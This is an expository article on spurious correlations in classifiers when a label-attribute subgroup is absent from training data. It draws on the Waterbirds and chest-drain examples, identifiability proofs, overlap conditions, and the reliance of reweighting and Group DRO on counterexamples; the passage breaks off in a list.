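# Spurious correlations without counterexamples: learning when a subgroup is missing from the training data

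## What does it mean for a subgroup to be missing from the training data?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label a photograph "landbird" or "waterbird", or a chest X-ray "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". A learning algorithm fits the rule for choosing the category to a training set, a collection of correctly labeled inputs, in the hope that the rule will also work on other inputs. Sometimes the rule fails on them because a training set can contain patterns that don't hold elsewhere. If nearly all the training photographs of waterbirds show water in the background, a classifier can score well by using the water and ignoring the bird. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation.

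Most remedies for spurious correlations give more weight in training to the exceptions, such as the few waterbirds photographed on land. The problem is harder when the training set has no exceptions, or is missing one kind of exception.

### The Waterbirds images

The bird example is a real dataset, and much of the research on spurious correlations uses it. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cropped birds out of photographs from one collection, which includes an outline of each bird, and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Because the researchers chose the backgrounds,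 they could set how often bird and background match. In the training set, they match for 95% of the waterbirds and 95% of the landbirds.

The core feature is the property that should decide the label, here the bird. The spurious attribute is a property that is correlated with the label in training but does not decide it, here the background. Whether the background is spurious depends on the task, not on the pixels. For example, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, also trained classifiers on an inverted version of the problem, where the label is the background and the bird is the spurious attribute.

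A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and the 4,795 training images fall into them like this:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | 1,057 |

The landbirds on land and the waterbirds on water are the majority groups. The landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land are the minority groups. The 240 images in the minority groups are counterexamples, or training examples in which the spurious attribute points to the wrong label.

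Readers who look up these counts elsewhere may find the labels swapped. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water and 1,057 as the number of landbirds on land, and it swaps the two smaller counts in the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues make the same mistake. The percentages don't reveal the error, because each kind of bird splits 95 to 5 between its two backgrounds in both versions. But in the original paper, Sagawa and colleagues identify the smallest group as the 56 waterbirds on land, so landbirds are the common class, with about 77% of the training images.

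### Why average accuracy hides the problem

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training data:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the model, and the loss $\ell$ penalizes predictions that differ from the label. Every image counts equally, so the landbirds on land together carry about 62 times the weight of the waterbirds on land. The spurious attribute doesn't appear in the formula, so standard training doesn't require anyone to have recorded it or even thought of it.

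A shortcut rule that answers "waterbird" for every water background and "landbird" for every land background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) right, but it gets every counterexample wrong. These errors barely lower average accuracy, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any test group, which is zero for this rule.

Real networks usually fall somewhere in between. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds until it fitted the training set almost perfectly, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images and 60.0% on the worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so 97.3% estimates the network's accuracy on data with the same group proportions.

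To measure the rare groups reliably, they had split each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds in the test set and in the validation set, the images held back for tuning. A group can be absent from training and still count towards worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the groups in the test set. As they point out, the validation set in an ordinary project would be a random slice of the training data, so it would have the same gaps.

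### Emptying the cells

The three most important situations differ only in which cells of the table contain any images. The last column gives the share of training images that the crude background rule classifies correctly.

| Training set | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Background rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 95.0% |
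| Single missing group | 3,498 | 184 | 0 | 1,057 | 96.1% |
| Complete correlation | 3,498 | 0 | 0 | 1,057 | 100% |

The correlation in the original dataset is partial, meaning that the attribute usually agrees with the label but every group has some training examples. The correlation would still be partial if agreement were much higher than 95%. For example, a million images with 99.9% agreement would contain a thousand counterexamples.

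Deleting the 56 waterbirds on land creates a single missing group, meaning one combination of label and attribute has no training examples while the others have some. Every training image with a land background now shows a landbird. A water background still doesn't determine the label, because 184 of the 1,241 images with water show a landbird. Those 184 images are the only evidence against the background rule left in the training data.

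Removing the 184 landbirds on water as well makes the correlation complete, meaning that the attribute predicts every training label and there are no counterexamples. The term "complete" comes from Lee and colleagues, who built such a dataset by keeping only the majority groups and named it Waterbirds-CC. Kirichenko and colleagues did the same thing but called it 100% spurious correlation.

The last column is a poor guide to how serious the gap is, because removing the 56 images eliminates a whole group but changes the figure by only about one percentage point. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) includes a test on ColorMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in different colours, in which the four groups make up 50, 0, 10 and 40% of the training data. If the two largest groups are the ones where colour agrees with the label, the two agree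 in 90% of cases. This is a weaker correlation than in ordinary Waterbirds, even though one group is missing. A correlation figure below 100% therefore doesn't show whether every group is present.

With more labels or attribute values, the table has more cells and more possible patterns of empty cells. Kirichenko and colleagues used a version of ColorMNIST with five classes of digits and five colours, which gives 25 cells. When each class always has its own colour, 20 of the 25 are empty. Many patterns have between one and 20 empty cells, and results for the two-by-two table don't automatically apply to them.

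A cell can be empty by chance. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a random draw of 100 images from the same mixture would contain none of them about 31% of the time. With 400 images, the chance falls below 1%. A cell can also be empty because the process that produced the data never yields the combination, for instance if every photographer of waterbirds worked from a boat. Collecting more images from the same source can fill the cell only if it is empty by chance.

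### Two conditions that look similar

Suppose the classifier is later tested on images of birds in a desert. No training image shows a desert with either kind of bird, so the desert adds a column to the table with both cells empty. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls this attribute generalization, where certain attribute values are "totally missing" in training but appear in testing. The paper's formula sets the probability of the attribute value given the label to zero. On its own, the formula could also describe a single empty cell, but the wording fairly clearly refers to a whole empty column.

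A missing group is a new combination of a class and a background that each appear in the training data, which makes it different from a new background such as a desert. A classifier trained without waterbirds on land has been trained on thousands of land backgrounds, all with landbirds, and may have learned to treat land as evidence for "landbird". It may also misclassify birds in deserts, but the training set had no desert images that could teach it a misleading association.

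A group can also be present but unmarked. Most image collections record the label but not the background, so nobody has filled in the table. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes this as the situation in many real applications. A family of methods addresses it, including the well-known *Just Train Twice* (2021), whose subtitle promises group robustness "without training group information". These methods try to find the minority examples without group labels, which presupposes that such examples exist. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that the training images have no attribute labels but that all groups are present in the training, validation and test data. An annotator could recover the table for Waterbirds by sorting its 4,795 images by background, but if the cell for waterbirds on land were empty, the sorting would only show that it was empty.

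### One name for several situations

Researchers use "spurious correlation" for most of these situations, often without saying which one they mean. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines the term very broadly, as any pair of label and attribute for which the label's probability given the attribute differs from its overall probability. In the original Waterbirds training set, 23% of all images show a waterbird, compared with 85% of images with a water background. Removing the counterexamples raises the 85% to 100%, but both versions of the dataset satisfy the definition.

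Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define spurious correlation more narrowly. In their definition, the attribute occurs with more than one label, and the model fails on examples where the attribute occurs with the less usual label. Read strictly, this definition excludes complete correlation. The 2025 ColorMNIST paper instead describes the absence of one group as a cause of "extreme spurious correlations", although the colour rule in its experiment is still wrong for a tenth of the training data.

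The wider problem has also been studied under several names. Ye and colleagues list shortcuts, dataset biases, group robustness and simplicity bias. The title of a 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* gives "Shortcut Learning" and "Clever Hans" as alternatives. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

Most papers on spurious correlations probably study partial ones, because the standard benchmarks contain mostly those. Yang and colleagues compiled 12 datasets and gave the size of the smallest training group for ten of them. That group has 56 examples in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair and the rare group is blond men. Only one of the ten, NICO++, has an empty group, and its 60 classes and six attribute values make 360 groups. Good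 results across such a collection mostly show that a method can make good use of scarce counterexamples, which is useful, but they don't show how it performs without any.

### Chest drains

The pasted birds are convenient but a little artificial, and a medical example has the same structure. In pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a thin tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that many of the pneumothorax images in a chest X-ray dataset also show a drain. A classifier can learn to detect the drain. It will then do well on patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed and treated, but badly on untreated patients, who urgently need a diagnosis.

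The collapsed lung is the core feature, and the drain is the spurious attribute. The counterexamples are untreated patients with a collapsed lung and patients who have a drain but no collapsed lung.

The drain is also an example of an attribute that nobody had labeled. NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, came with labels for 14 conditions but none for drains. Cheplygina et al. (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, had people without medical training mark the drains in 3,709 of its pneumothorax images. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) adds machine-generated drain labels for the images without pneumothorax. All four combinations of drain and pneumothorax occur, so the correlation is partial.

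*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses training data constructed so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases show a drain. For one of its two datasets, the drain labels come from another classifier, and the researchers kept only that classifier's most confident predictions. With such labels, the few images in a nearly empty cell could be labelling errors.

A hospital could easily create one of the harder cases by collecting its pneumothorax images from a ward where every such patient already had a drain. The training data would then contain no untreated cases, so one group would be missing. If the hospital also took its comparison images from outpatients, none of whom had a drain, the correlation between drains and pneumothorax would be complete, and a drain detector would fit the training labels perfectly.

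## Why can the training data alone not show which feature is the right one?

When the correlation is complete, the bird and the background always match, so the same training set could belong to a bird-recognition task or a background-recognition task. A short proof shows that this ambiguity limits every learning algorithm.

### Two worlds with the same training data

The version of Waterbirds with only the majority groups has 3,498 landbirds on land, with label 0, and 1,057 waterbirds on water, with label 1. Let $b(x)$ be the kind of bird in image $x$ (0 for a landbird, 1 for a waterbird) and $s(x)$ the background (0 for land, 1 for water). The correct label of every image is $b(x)$ in the "bird world" and $s(x)$ in the "background world".

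1. Every training image has $b(x) = s(x)$, so both worlds give it the same label. The two training sets are identical.
2. A learning algorithm computes its model $h$ from the training set, so it returns the same $h$ in both worlds. If the algorithm uses random numbers, give it the same ones in each.
3. Every image from the missing groups has $b(x) \neq s(x)$. With only two labels available, $h(x)$ equals one of them and not the other, so the model is right about that image in one world and wrong in the other.

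The model's accuracies on the missing groups therefore satisfy

$$\text{acc}_{\text{bird}}(h) + \text{acc}_{\text{background}}(h) = 100\%,$$

and at least one of them is 50% or less. Worst-group accuracy in that world is also 50% or less, because the worst group can't do better than the average of the missing ones. A model that flips a coin whenever bird and background disagree expects 50% in both worlds, and no algorithm can guarantee more than that. The bird rule scores 100% in one world and 0% in the other.

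The proof doesn't depend on the number of images. A million more photographs from the same source would all have matching birds and backgrounds, and so would any validation images held back from that source. Complete correlation differs in this way from an accidental match in a small dataset. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers an irrelevant yes-or-no feature that takes either value with equal probability. The chance that it has the same value in all $n$ examples of a class is $2^{1-n}$, which for 20 examples is about one in 524,000. More data quickly makes such accidents very unlikely, but it doesn't remove a match that comes from how someone collected the photographs.

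*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a more general form of the argument. The learner receives labeled training examples and unlabeled target examples, which come from the setting where the model will be used. The paper constructs two labeling rules that agree on everything the training source can produce and disagree on every target example, so any classifier's target error rates under the two rules add up to 1. For any learner and any sample size, under at least one of the two rules, the learner therefore has at least an even chance of mislabeling half or more of the target data. Unlabeled target examples don't remove the ambiguity unless a further assumption connects them to the labels.

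Assuming that some simple rule works well on both the training data and the target data does not show which feature is the right one. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) starts from an assumption of this kind, and it seems reasonable, since without it the training task would have little to do with the real one. But the assumption holds both in the bird world, where the bird rule works everywhere, and in the background world, where the background rule does. It therefore guarantees that a good rule exists without identifying it, and a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues confirms that it is not enough.

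### What counterexamples add, and what they assume

In the original Waterbirds training set, the background rule is wrong on 240 of 4,795 images, or about 5%, and the bird rule is wrong on none. The proof fails at its first step, because in the background world those 240 images would have the opposite labels. The two training sets differ, so an algorithm can return a different model for each. (Whether a neural network actually makes good use of 240 images is a separate, empirical question.)

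However, the 240 images refute the background rule only if the right feature determines the label without error. Otherwise, the labels could follow the background with 240 mistakes, and whoever assembled the pictures could have chosen each bird to match its label, even when the label was wrong. This is a far-fetched account of Waterbirds, whose construction is public, but the images and labels don't contradict it.

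Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example where neither account is silly. Each image has a shape and a colour, both with two possible values. Over the whole dataset, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour agrees 85% of the time, and every combination of shape, colour and label occurs. Two processes could have produced these data:

- The label follows the shape, with 25% noise. The colour then matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
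- The label follows the colour, with 15% noise. The shape then matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 70% in the other.

If nobody records which half an image came from, the two processes give exactly the same distribution. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, when data is pooled from several settings, another process with a different set of causal features can produce the same distribution. So when labels are noisy, a training set may not determine the core feature even if it includes examples of every group.

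### The AND rule

A single missing group is harder to think about, because the remaining counterexamples already exclude the background rule. Suppose the labels are clean and only the waterbirds on land are absent. Consider a rule that answers "waterbird" only if the bird is a waterbird *and* the background is water:

| Combination | Training images | Bird rule | Background rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
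| Landbird on land | 3,498 | landbird | landbird | landbird |
| Landbird on water | 184 | landbird | waterbird | landbird |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | waterbird | waterbird | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | 0 | waterbird | landbird | landbird |

The AND rule fits all 4,739 training images, as the bird rule does, but it misclassifies every waterbird on land. The same proof works with an "AND world" in place of the background world. The model's accuracies on the missing group in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or less.

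A model that follows the AND rule does use the bird, so it would pass an inspection that only checks whether it uses the core feature. Its average accuracy is also high. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 642 waterbirds on land among the 5,794 test images, so the AND rule would classify 89% of the test set correctly. If the test set had the same proportions as the original training data, that figure would be almost 99%.

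The AND rule is quite natural for chest X-rays, though it may seem contrived for birds. Suppose every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data has a drain, and some patients without a collapsed lung have one too. A model could then learn to report a collapsed lung only when it detects both the collapse and the drain. That rule would be correct if the label meant "treated collapsed lung". A radiologist knows which meaning the hospital intends, but the training X-rays and their labels are the same under both.

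Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four combinations, and a rule gives each combination one of two labels, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. If clean training data cover all four combinations, exactly one rule fits. Each missing combination doubles the number of rules that fit. With one missing, both the bird rule and the AND rule fit. With complete correlation, two combinations are missing and four rules fit, including the background rule and an OR rule that answers "waterbird" if either the bird or the background indicates one. In the version of ColorMNIST with five digit classes and five colours, 20 combinations are missing and each could take any of five labels, so $5^{20}$ rules fit, or about 95 trillion.

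### The near-optimal set

Lee and colleagues give a name to the collection of rules that the data can't separate. For a data distribution $p$, a set of possible models $\mathcal{F}$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the expected loss of $f$ on examples from $p$. All its members do well on new examples from the training source, so held-out data from that source are as unhelpful as the training data for choosing among them.

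The tolerance $\varepsilon$ affects which rules the data exclude. If the loss is the error rate and $\varepsilon$ is zero, the original Waterbirds data exclude the AND rule. But that rule makes only 56 errors in 4,795 images, or 1.2%, so with a tolerance of 2% it belongs to the near-optimal set even though no group is missing. A very rare group differs in principle from an absent one, but anyone who judges models by average accuracy could easily treat them alike.

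To illustrate how to choose within the set, Lee and colleagues imagine training images of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier uses the animal and another uses the background, and both are perfect on the training data. The label of a single image of a cow in the desert shows which of those two is right, but it isn't enough to choose among all four rules. If the label is "cow", the OR rule (answer "cow" for a cow or for grass) is still possible, and ruling it out requires a labeled image of a camel on grass.

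### Underspecification

This is a special case of a wider problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. One of the paper's examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. Both $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 4$ and $\beta = 0.35$ with $D = 10$ give a growth rate of 0.25 per day, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 36% in the second. In the paper's simulation, some predicted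 peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

They also found the problem in real genetic data. Some gene variants occur together so consistently that it's hard to find out which one affects a trait, as with birds and backgrounds. The researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using a different choice of variants from the same clusters. The predictors were about equally accurate for British participants, but their accuracy varied far more for other participants. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135, so a good result on the British test set did little to show which predictor would transfer.

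D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the spurious attribute does improve predictions on the training distribution. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the image didn't show, so the most accurate model for those images would use the ink. When the correlation is complete and the labels are clean, by contrast, the bird rule is already perfect on the training distribution and the background can't improve it. The standard training objective therefore neither rules out the bird rule nor favors it.

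### The overlap condition

D'Amour and colleagues trace underspecified failures to a lack of "positivity", a term from causal inference, the study of how to estimate the effects of actions from data. As *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) notes, positivity is also known as overlap. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the effect of a drug from hospital records by comparing treated and untreated patients with the same characteristics $X$. Overlap requires every kind of patient to have some chance of receiving the drug and some chance of not receiving it:

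$$0 < P(\text{treated} \mid X) < 1.$$

If every patient over 80 received the drug, the records contain no untreated patients over 80 to compare them with.

In Waterbirds, the background corresponds to the patient's characteristics and the kind of bird to the treatment. Overlap holds in the original training set, but only barely for land, where 1.6% of the images show a waterbird, according to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023). If those images are removed, overlap fails for land. If background and kind of bird are completely correlated, it fails for water as well.

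*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) uses a machine learning version of the condition, which requires the training distribution to have a density of at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ at every input that the target distribution can produce. The paper uses points in a square to show what goes wrong when the condition fails. The training points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, the target points lie in the other two, and the label depends on whether a point is in the upper half. A rule that separates left from right fits the training points perfectly and gets every target point wrong.

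Importance weighting depends on this condition. It multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio of its target density to its training density, so that the weighted training set resembles the target data. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the weighted loss equals the true target loss if the training distribution covers everything in the target distribution. Otherwise it is always too low, because it leaves out the loss on the uncovered part. Much of the theory also assumes that the ratio has an upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) relaxes that assumption, which helps with extremely rare groups but not with absent ones, because computing their ratio would require dividing by zero.

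Epidemiologists also distinguish groups that are missing from the data by chance from groups that cannot exist. In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) present a table in which all 15 people with one combination of characteristics took some action, so there is nobody to compare them with. The table would look the same whether such people always take the action or each has a 1% chance of not taking it, and we can only tell which is true from background knowledge.

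Researchers can still get an estimate by assuming a statistical model. In the same example, a regression with no interaction term, meaning that each characteristic has its own effect and the two have no special joint effect, assigns a sensible probability to the empty cell. Ruling out the AND rule for birds takes a similar assumption. Flexible algorithms also need one. Zivich and colleagues tried a random forest, an average of many decision trees, and its estimates were close to the regression's when each end branch had to contain at least ten people. With a minimum of five, the estimated chance of avoiding the action could be zero, and the calculation failed.

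Overlap is also harder to satisfy than the two-by-two table suggests. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that the more characteristics researchers record, the closer those characteristics come to predicting the treatment perfectly for some subgroup. Photographs differ in many ways, including lighting, season and camera angle. Twelve yes-or-no attributes and two kinds of bird make 8,192 combinations, more than the number of training images in Waterbirds. Some combinations must therefore be missing from any dataset of that size, yet classifiers often work on combinations they were not trained on.

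### What the proof leaves open

A classifier trained under complete correlation can still succeed, because the proof limits only what an algorithm can guarantee in both worlds. An algorithm that always uses the bird rather than the background does perfectly in the world where the bird determines the label, and people who collect pictures of birds usually do want a bird classifier. The proof doesn't cover how often each world occurs.

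The algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, determines which feature the model learns. According to Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, when several features predict the label, standard training gives a neural network the rule that best matches the algorithm's biases. The bias may come from the network's design, the optimisation method or earlier training on other data.

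But the same bias can help on one task and hurt on another. Lin and colleagues found this when they turned their shape-and-colour example into two image datasets. The label followed the shape in one dataset and the colour in the other, and the spurious attribute matched the label in only 10% of the test images. Standard training reached 80.1% test accuracy when colour was the core feature and 14.5% when shape was. EIIL, which tries to reconstruct the two halves of the training data from the behaviour of a first model, showed the opposite pattern, with 17.8% for colour and 67.2% for shape. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in both halves, reached 84.7% for colour and 66.4% for shape. Unlike the other two methods, it was given a record of which half each training image came from.

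## Why do reweighting and group-robust training need examples of every group?

A network's inductive bias can lead it to learn the wrong feature, so researchers have developed training methods that help it learn the core feature instead. Nearly all of these methods rely on counterexamples, and removing the 240 counterexamples from Waterbirds shows which step of each method stops working.

### Giving rare groups more weight

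Reweighting multiplies the loss on each training image by a weight that depends on the image's group, usually so that all groups count equally. With $n$ images and $G$ groups, each group should have a total weight of $n/G$. Dividing that total among the $n_g$ images of group $g$ gives each image the weight

$$w_g = \frac{n}{G \, n_g}.$$

The training loss then becomes the plain average of the groups' average losses:

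$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{g_i}\,\ell_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell_i\right).$$

Here are the weights for Waterbirds, first with all four groups and then with one or two groups removed:

| | Images | Weight, all groups | Weight, one group missing | Weight, complete correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Landbird on land** | 3,498 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| **Landbird on water** | 184 | 6.5 | 8.6 | no images |
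| **Waterbird on land** | 56 | 21.4 | no images | no images |
| **Waterbird on water** | 1,057 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The weights raise the error of shortcut rules when all groups are present. The background rule gets 95% of the images right, but it fails on two of the four groups, so its weighted accuracy is only 50%. The AND rule, which answers "waterbird" only for a waterbird on water, has an error rate of 1.2% without weights and 25% with them.

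The formula is undefined when $n_g$ is zero, so a programmer has to leave out the empty group. The AND rule is then right on every remaining group, so its weighted error is zero whatever the weights are. The same is true of the background rule under complete correlation. In that case the two remaining groups are the two classes, and the weights only compensate for landbirds being more common.

The change at zero is abrupt. A group of 56 images has a quarter of the total weight, and so does a group of one image, but a group of no images has none. What does change gradually is the reliability of the weighted loss. If the loss on each image varies independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the weighted average is

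$$\frac{\sigma^2}{G^2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_g},$$

and the smallest group contributes most of it. For Waterbirds, this is the variance that an unweighted average of about 650 images would have, even though the training set has 4,795. With ten waterbirds on land instead of 56, each would have a weight of 119, and the figure would fall to 150 images. With only one, its weight would be 1,185 and the figure would be 16. The network would then see the same photograph over and over, and it could memorize that photograph without learning anything general about waterbirds on land.

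### The size of the smallest group

Undersampling is a simpler way to balance the groups. It discards images at random until every group is as small as the smallest, so if one group is empty, it discards every image. On Waterbirds, where the smallest of the four groups has 56 images, it leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images and discards 95% of the data.

Undersampling works surprisingly well when every group has some examples, even though it discards data. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) compares published results for undersampling with those of the best competing methods. On Waterbirds, undersampling had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, against 87.6% for the best competing method. On the CelebA portraits, where it discards 97% of the data, the figures were 85.6% and 86.9%. It did much worse on MultiNLI,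 a collection of sentence pairs, with 68.9% against 78.0%.

To explain the good results, they asked how much the number of minority examples limits any algorithm. In their model, there is a majority group with $n_{\text{maj}}$ training examples and a minority group with $n_{\text{min}}$, and the test data contain equal shares of both. An algorithm's excess risk is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. They prove that, for every algorithm, there is a problem of this kind on which the expected excess risk is at least

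$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\text{min}}(2-\tau) + n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}.$$

Here $\tau$ measures how much the two groups' inputs overlap, from 0 (no input could come from both groups) to 1 (the groups have the same distribution). When $\tau$ is 0, the bound depends only on the number of minority examples, so adding majority examples doesn't lower it. Because of the cube root, halving the bound then takes eight times as many minority examples. Chatterji and colleagues also prove that a simple classifier trained on undersampled data has an excess risk of at most a constant times $1/n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}$. Therefore, when the overlap is small, no algorithm can improve on undersampling by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

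The bound is more informative about the trend than about actual error rates. For 56 minority examples and no overlap, it is only about 0.1 percentage points. It is also a worst case, because the theorem assumes little more than that the probability of each label changes gradually with the input. Real majority images can be more useful than in this worst case. A gull over the sea looks much like a gull in front of bamboo, so an algorithm that could use the resemblance would learn something about the minority group from the majority. This is consistent with the paper, which notes that an algorithm can beat undersampling if it uses additional structure in the problem.

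The trend did appear in a small experiment with real networks. The researchers started with 2,500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs, and tested on equal numbers of both. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding only cats made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original five-to-one ratio was less than two points better than adding only dogs. This experiment varied the size of a class, not of a group with an unusual background, so it is only indirect evidence about spurious correlations.

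### Minimizing the worst group's loss

Equal weights don't guarantee equal losses, because some groups are harder to fit than others. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) instead adjusts the weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues define its objective as the smallest possible loss on the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

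Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on the example and multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
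4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, with a step proportional to $q_g$.

Suppose all four weights are 0.25, the step size is 0.1 and the loss on the chosen group is 2. That group's weight rises to 0.29 and each of the others falls to 0.24. A group keeps gaining weight until the model does better on it.

An empty group stops group DRO at the first step, because there is no example to draw. If a program skipped the draw and recorded a loss of zero, the group's weight would shrink whenever another group's grew, as if the model were already perfect on it. Leaving the group out has the same effect as in reweighting, so with waterbirds on land missing, the AND rule scores as well as the bird rule. Under complete correlation, the maximum is taken over only two groups, all landbirds and all waterbirds. Group DRO then protects performance on the rarer class, but the background rule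 classifies both groups perfectly.

Group DRO also needs a model that can't fit all the training data. A large network can reach almost zero loss on every training image, which is close to optimal however the groups are weighted. When Sagawa and colleagues trained such networks to convergence, Group DRO was no better than standard training. When they raised the penalty on large parameters to 10,000 times its usual strength, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 21.3% with standard training and 84.6% with Group DRO. The restricted network had to make some errors, and the training objective determined which group they fell in. Under complete correlation there is no such trade-off, because a network that uses only the background already fits both groups.

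A further refinement adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a tuned constant. This term is larger for smaller groups, because a network's performance on a few training examples is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by another 5.9 points. For an empty group, $n_g$ is zero, so the term would be infinite for every model and couldn't help to choose between them.

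### What mixtures of groups can cover

Group DRO protects against every test distribution that is a mixture of the training groups. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, use this to explain when Group DRO works. In their ideal distribution, every combination of label and attribute is equally common, so the attribute gives no information about the label. If some mixture of the training groups equals this distribution, Group DRO has a good chance of learning the core feature, but otherwise it can fail.

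Their example of failure, translated to birds, has two photo collections that together include every combination of bird and background. Each collection has as many land backgrounds as water backgrounds. In the first, half the birds on land and all the birds on water are waterbirds. In the second, none of the birds on land and half the birds on water are waterbirds. If each collection is treated as a group, the share of waterbirds is 50 percentage points higher on water than on land in any mixture of the two. Giving more weight to the second collection adds landbirds on water, which are counterexamples, but it also adds landbirds on land. Grouping the images by bird and background instead would solve this problem, but it would not help with an empty group, because if no image shows a waterbird on land, no mixture of the groups will contain one.

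Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, try to go beyond mixtures of the training groups, pointing out that some other robust methods "can only reweight the observed training samples". Their method also prepares the model for altered versions of each group, in which examples keep their label but move a limited distance in the network's feature space. This could help when a group's few examples are unrepresentative. It is less promising for an empty group, which has no examples to move. Moving waterbirds on water far enough might produce something like waterbirds on land, but the distance measure doesn't favor changing the background over changing the bird, so a large enough move could just as well produce a landbird labeled "waterbird".

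### A group left out of the objective

A group can also be absent from the objective while its examples are still in the data, for instance because nobody realised that it mattered. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a proposition about this case. It assumes that there are at least two groups, that each has a positive share of the population, and that standard training and Group DRO both reach their best possible solutions. There is then at least one group for which omitting it from the Group DRO objective has one of these consequences:

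- The standard solution is also optimal for the reduced Group DRO objective.
- Some optimal solution of the reduced objective has a higher loss on the omitted group than the standard solution does.

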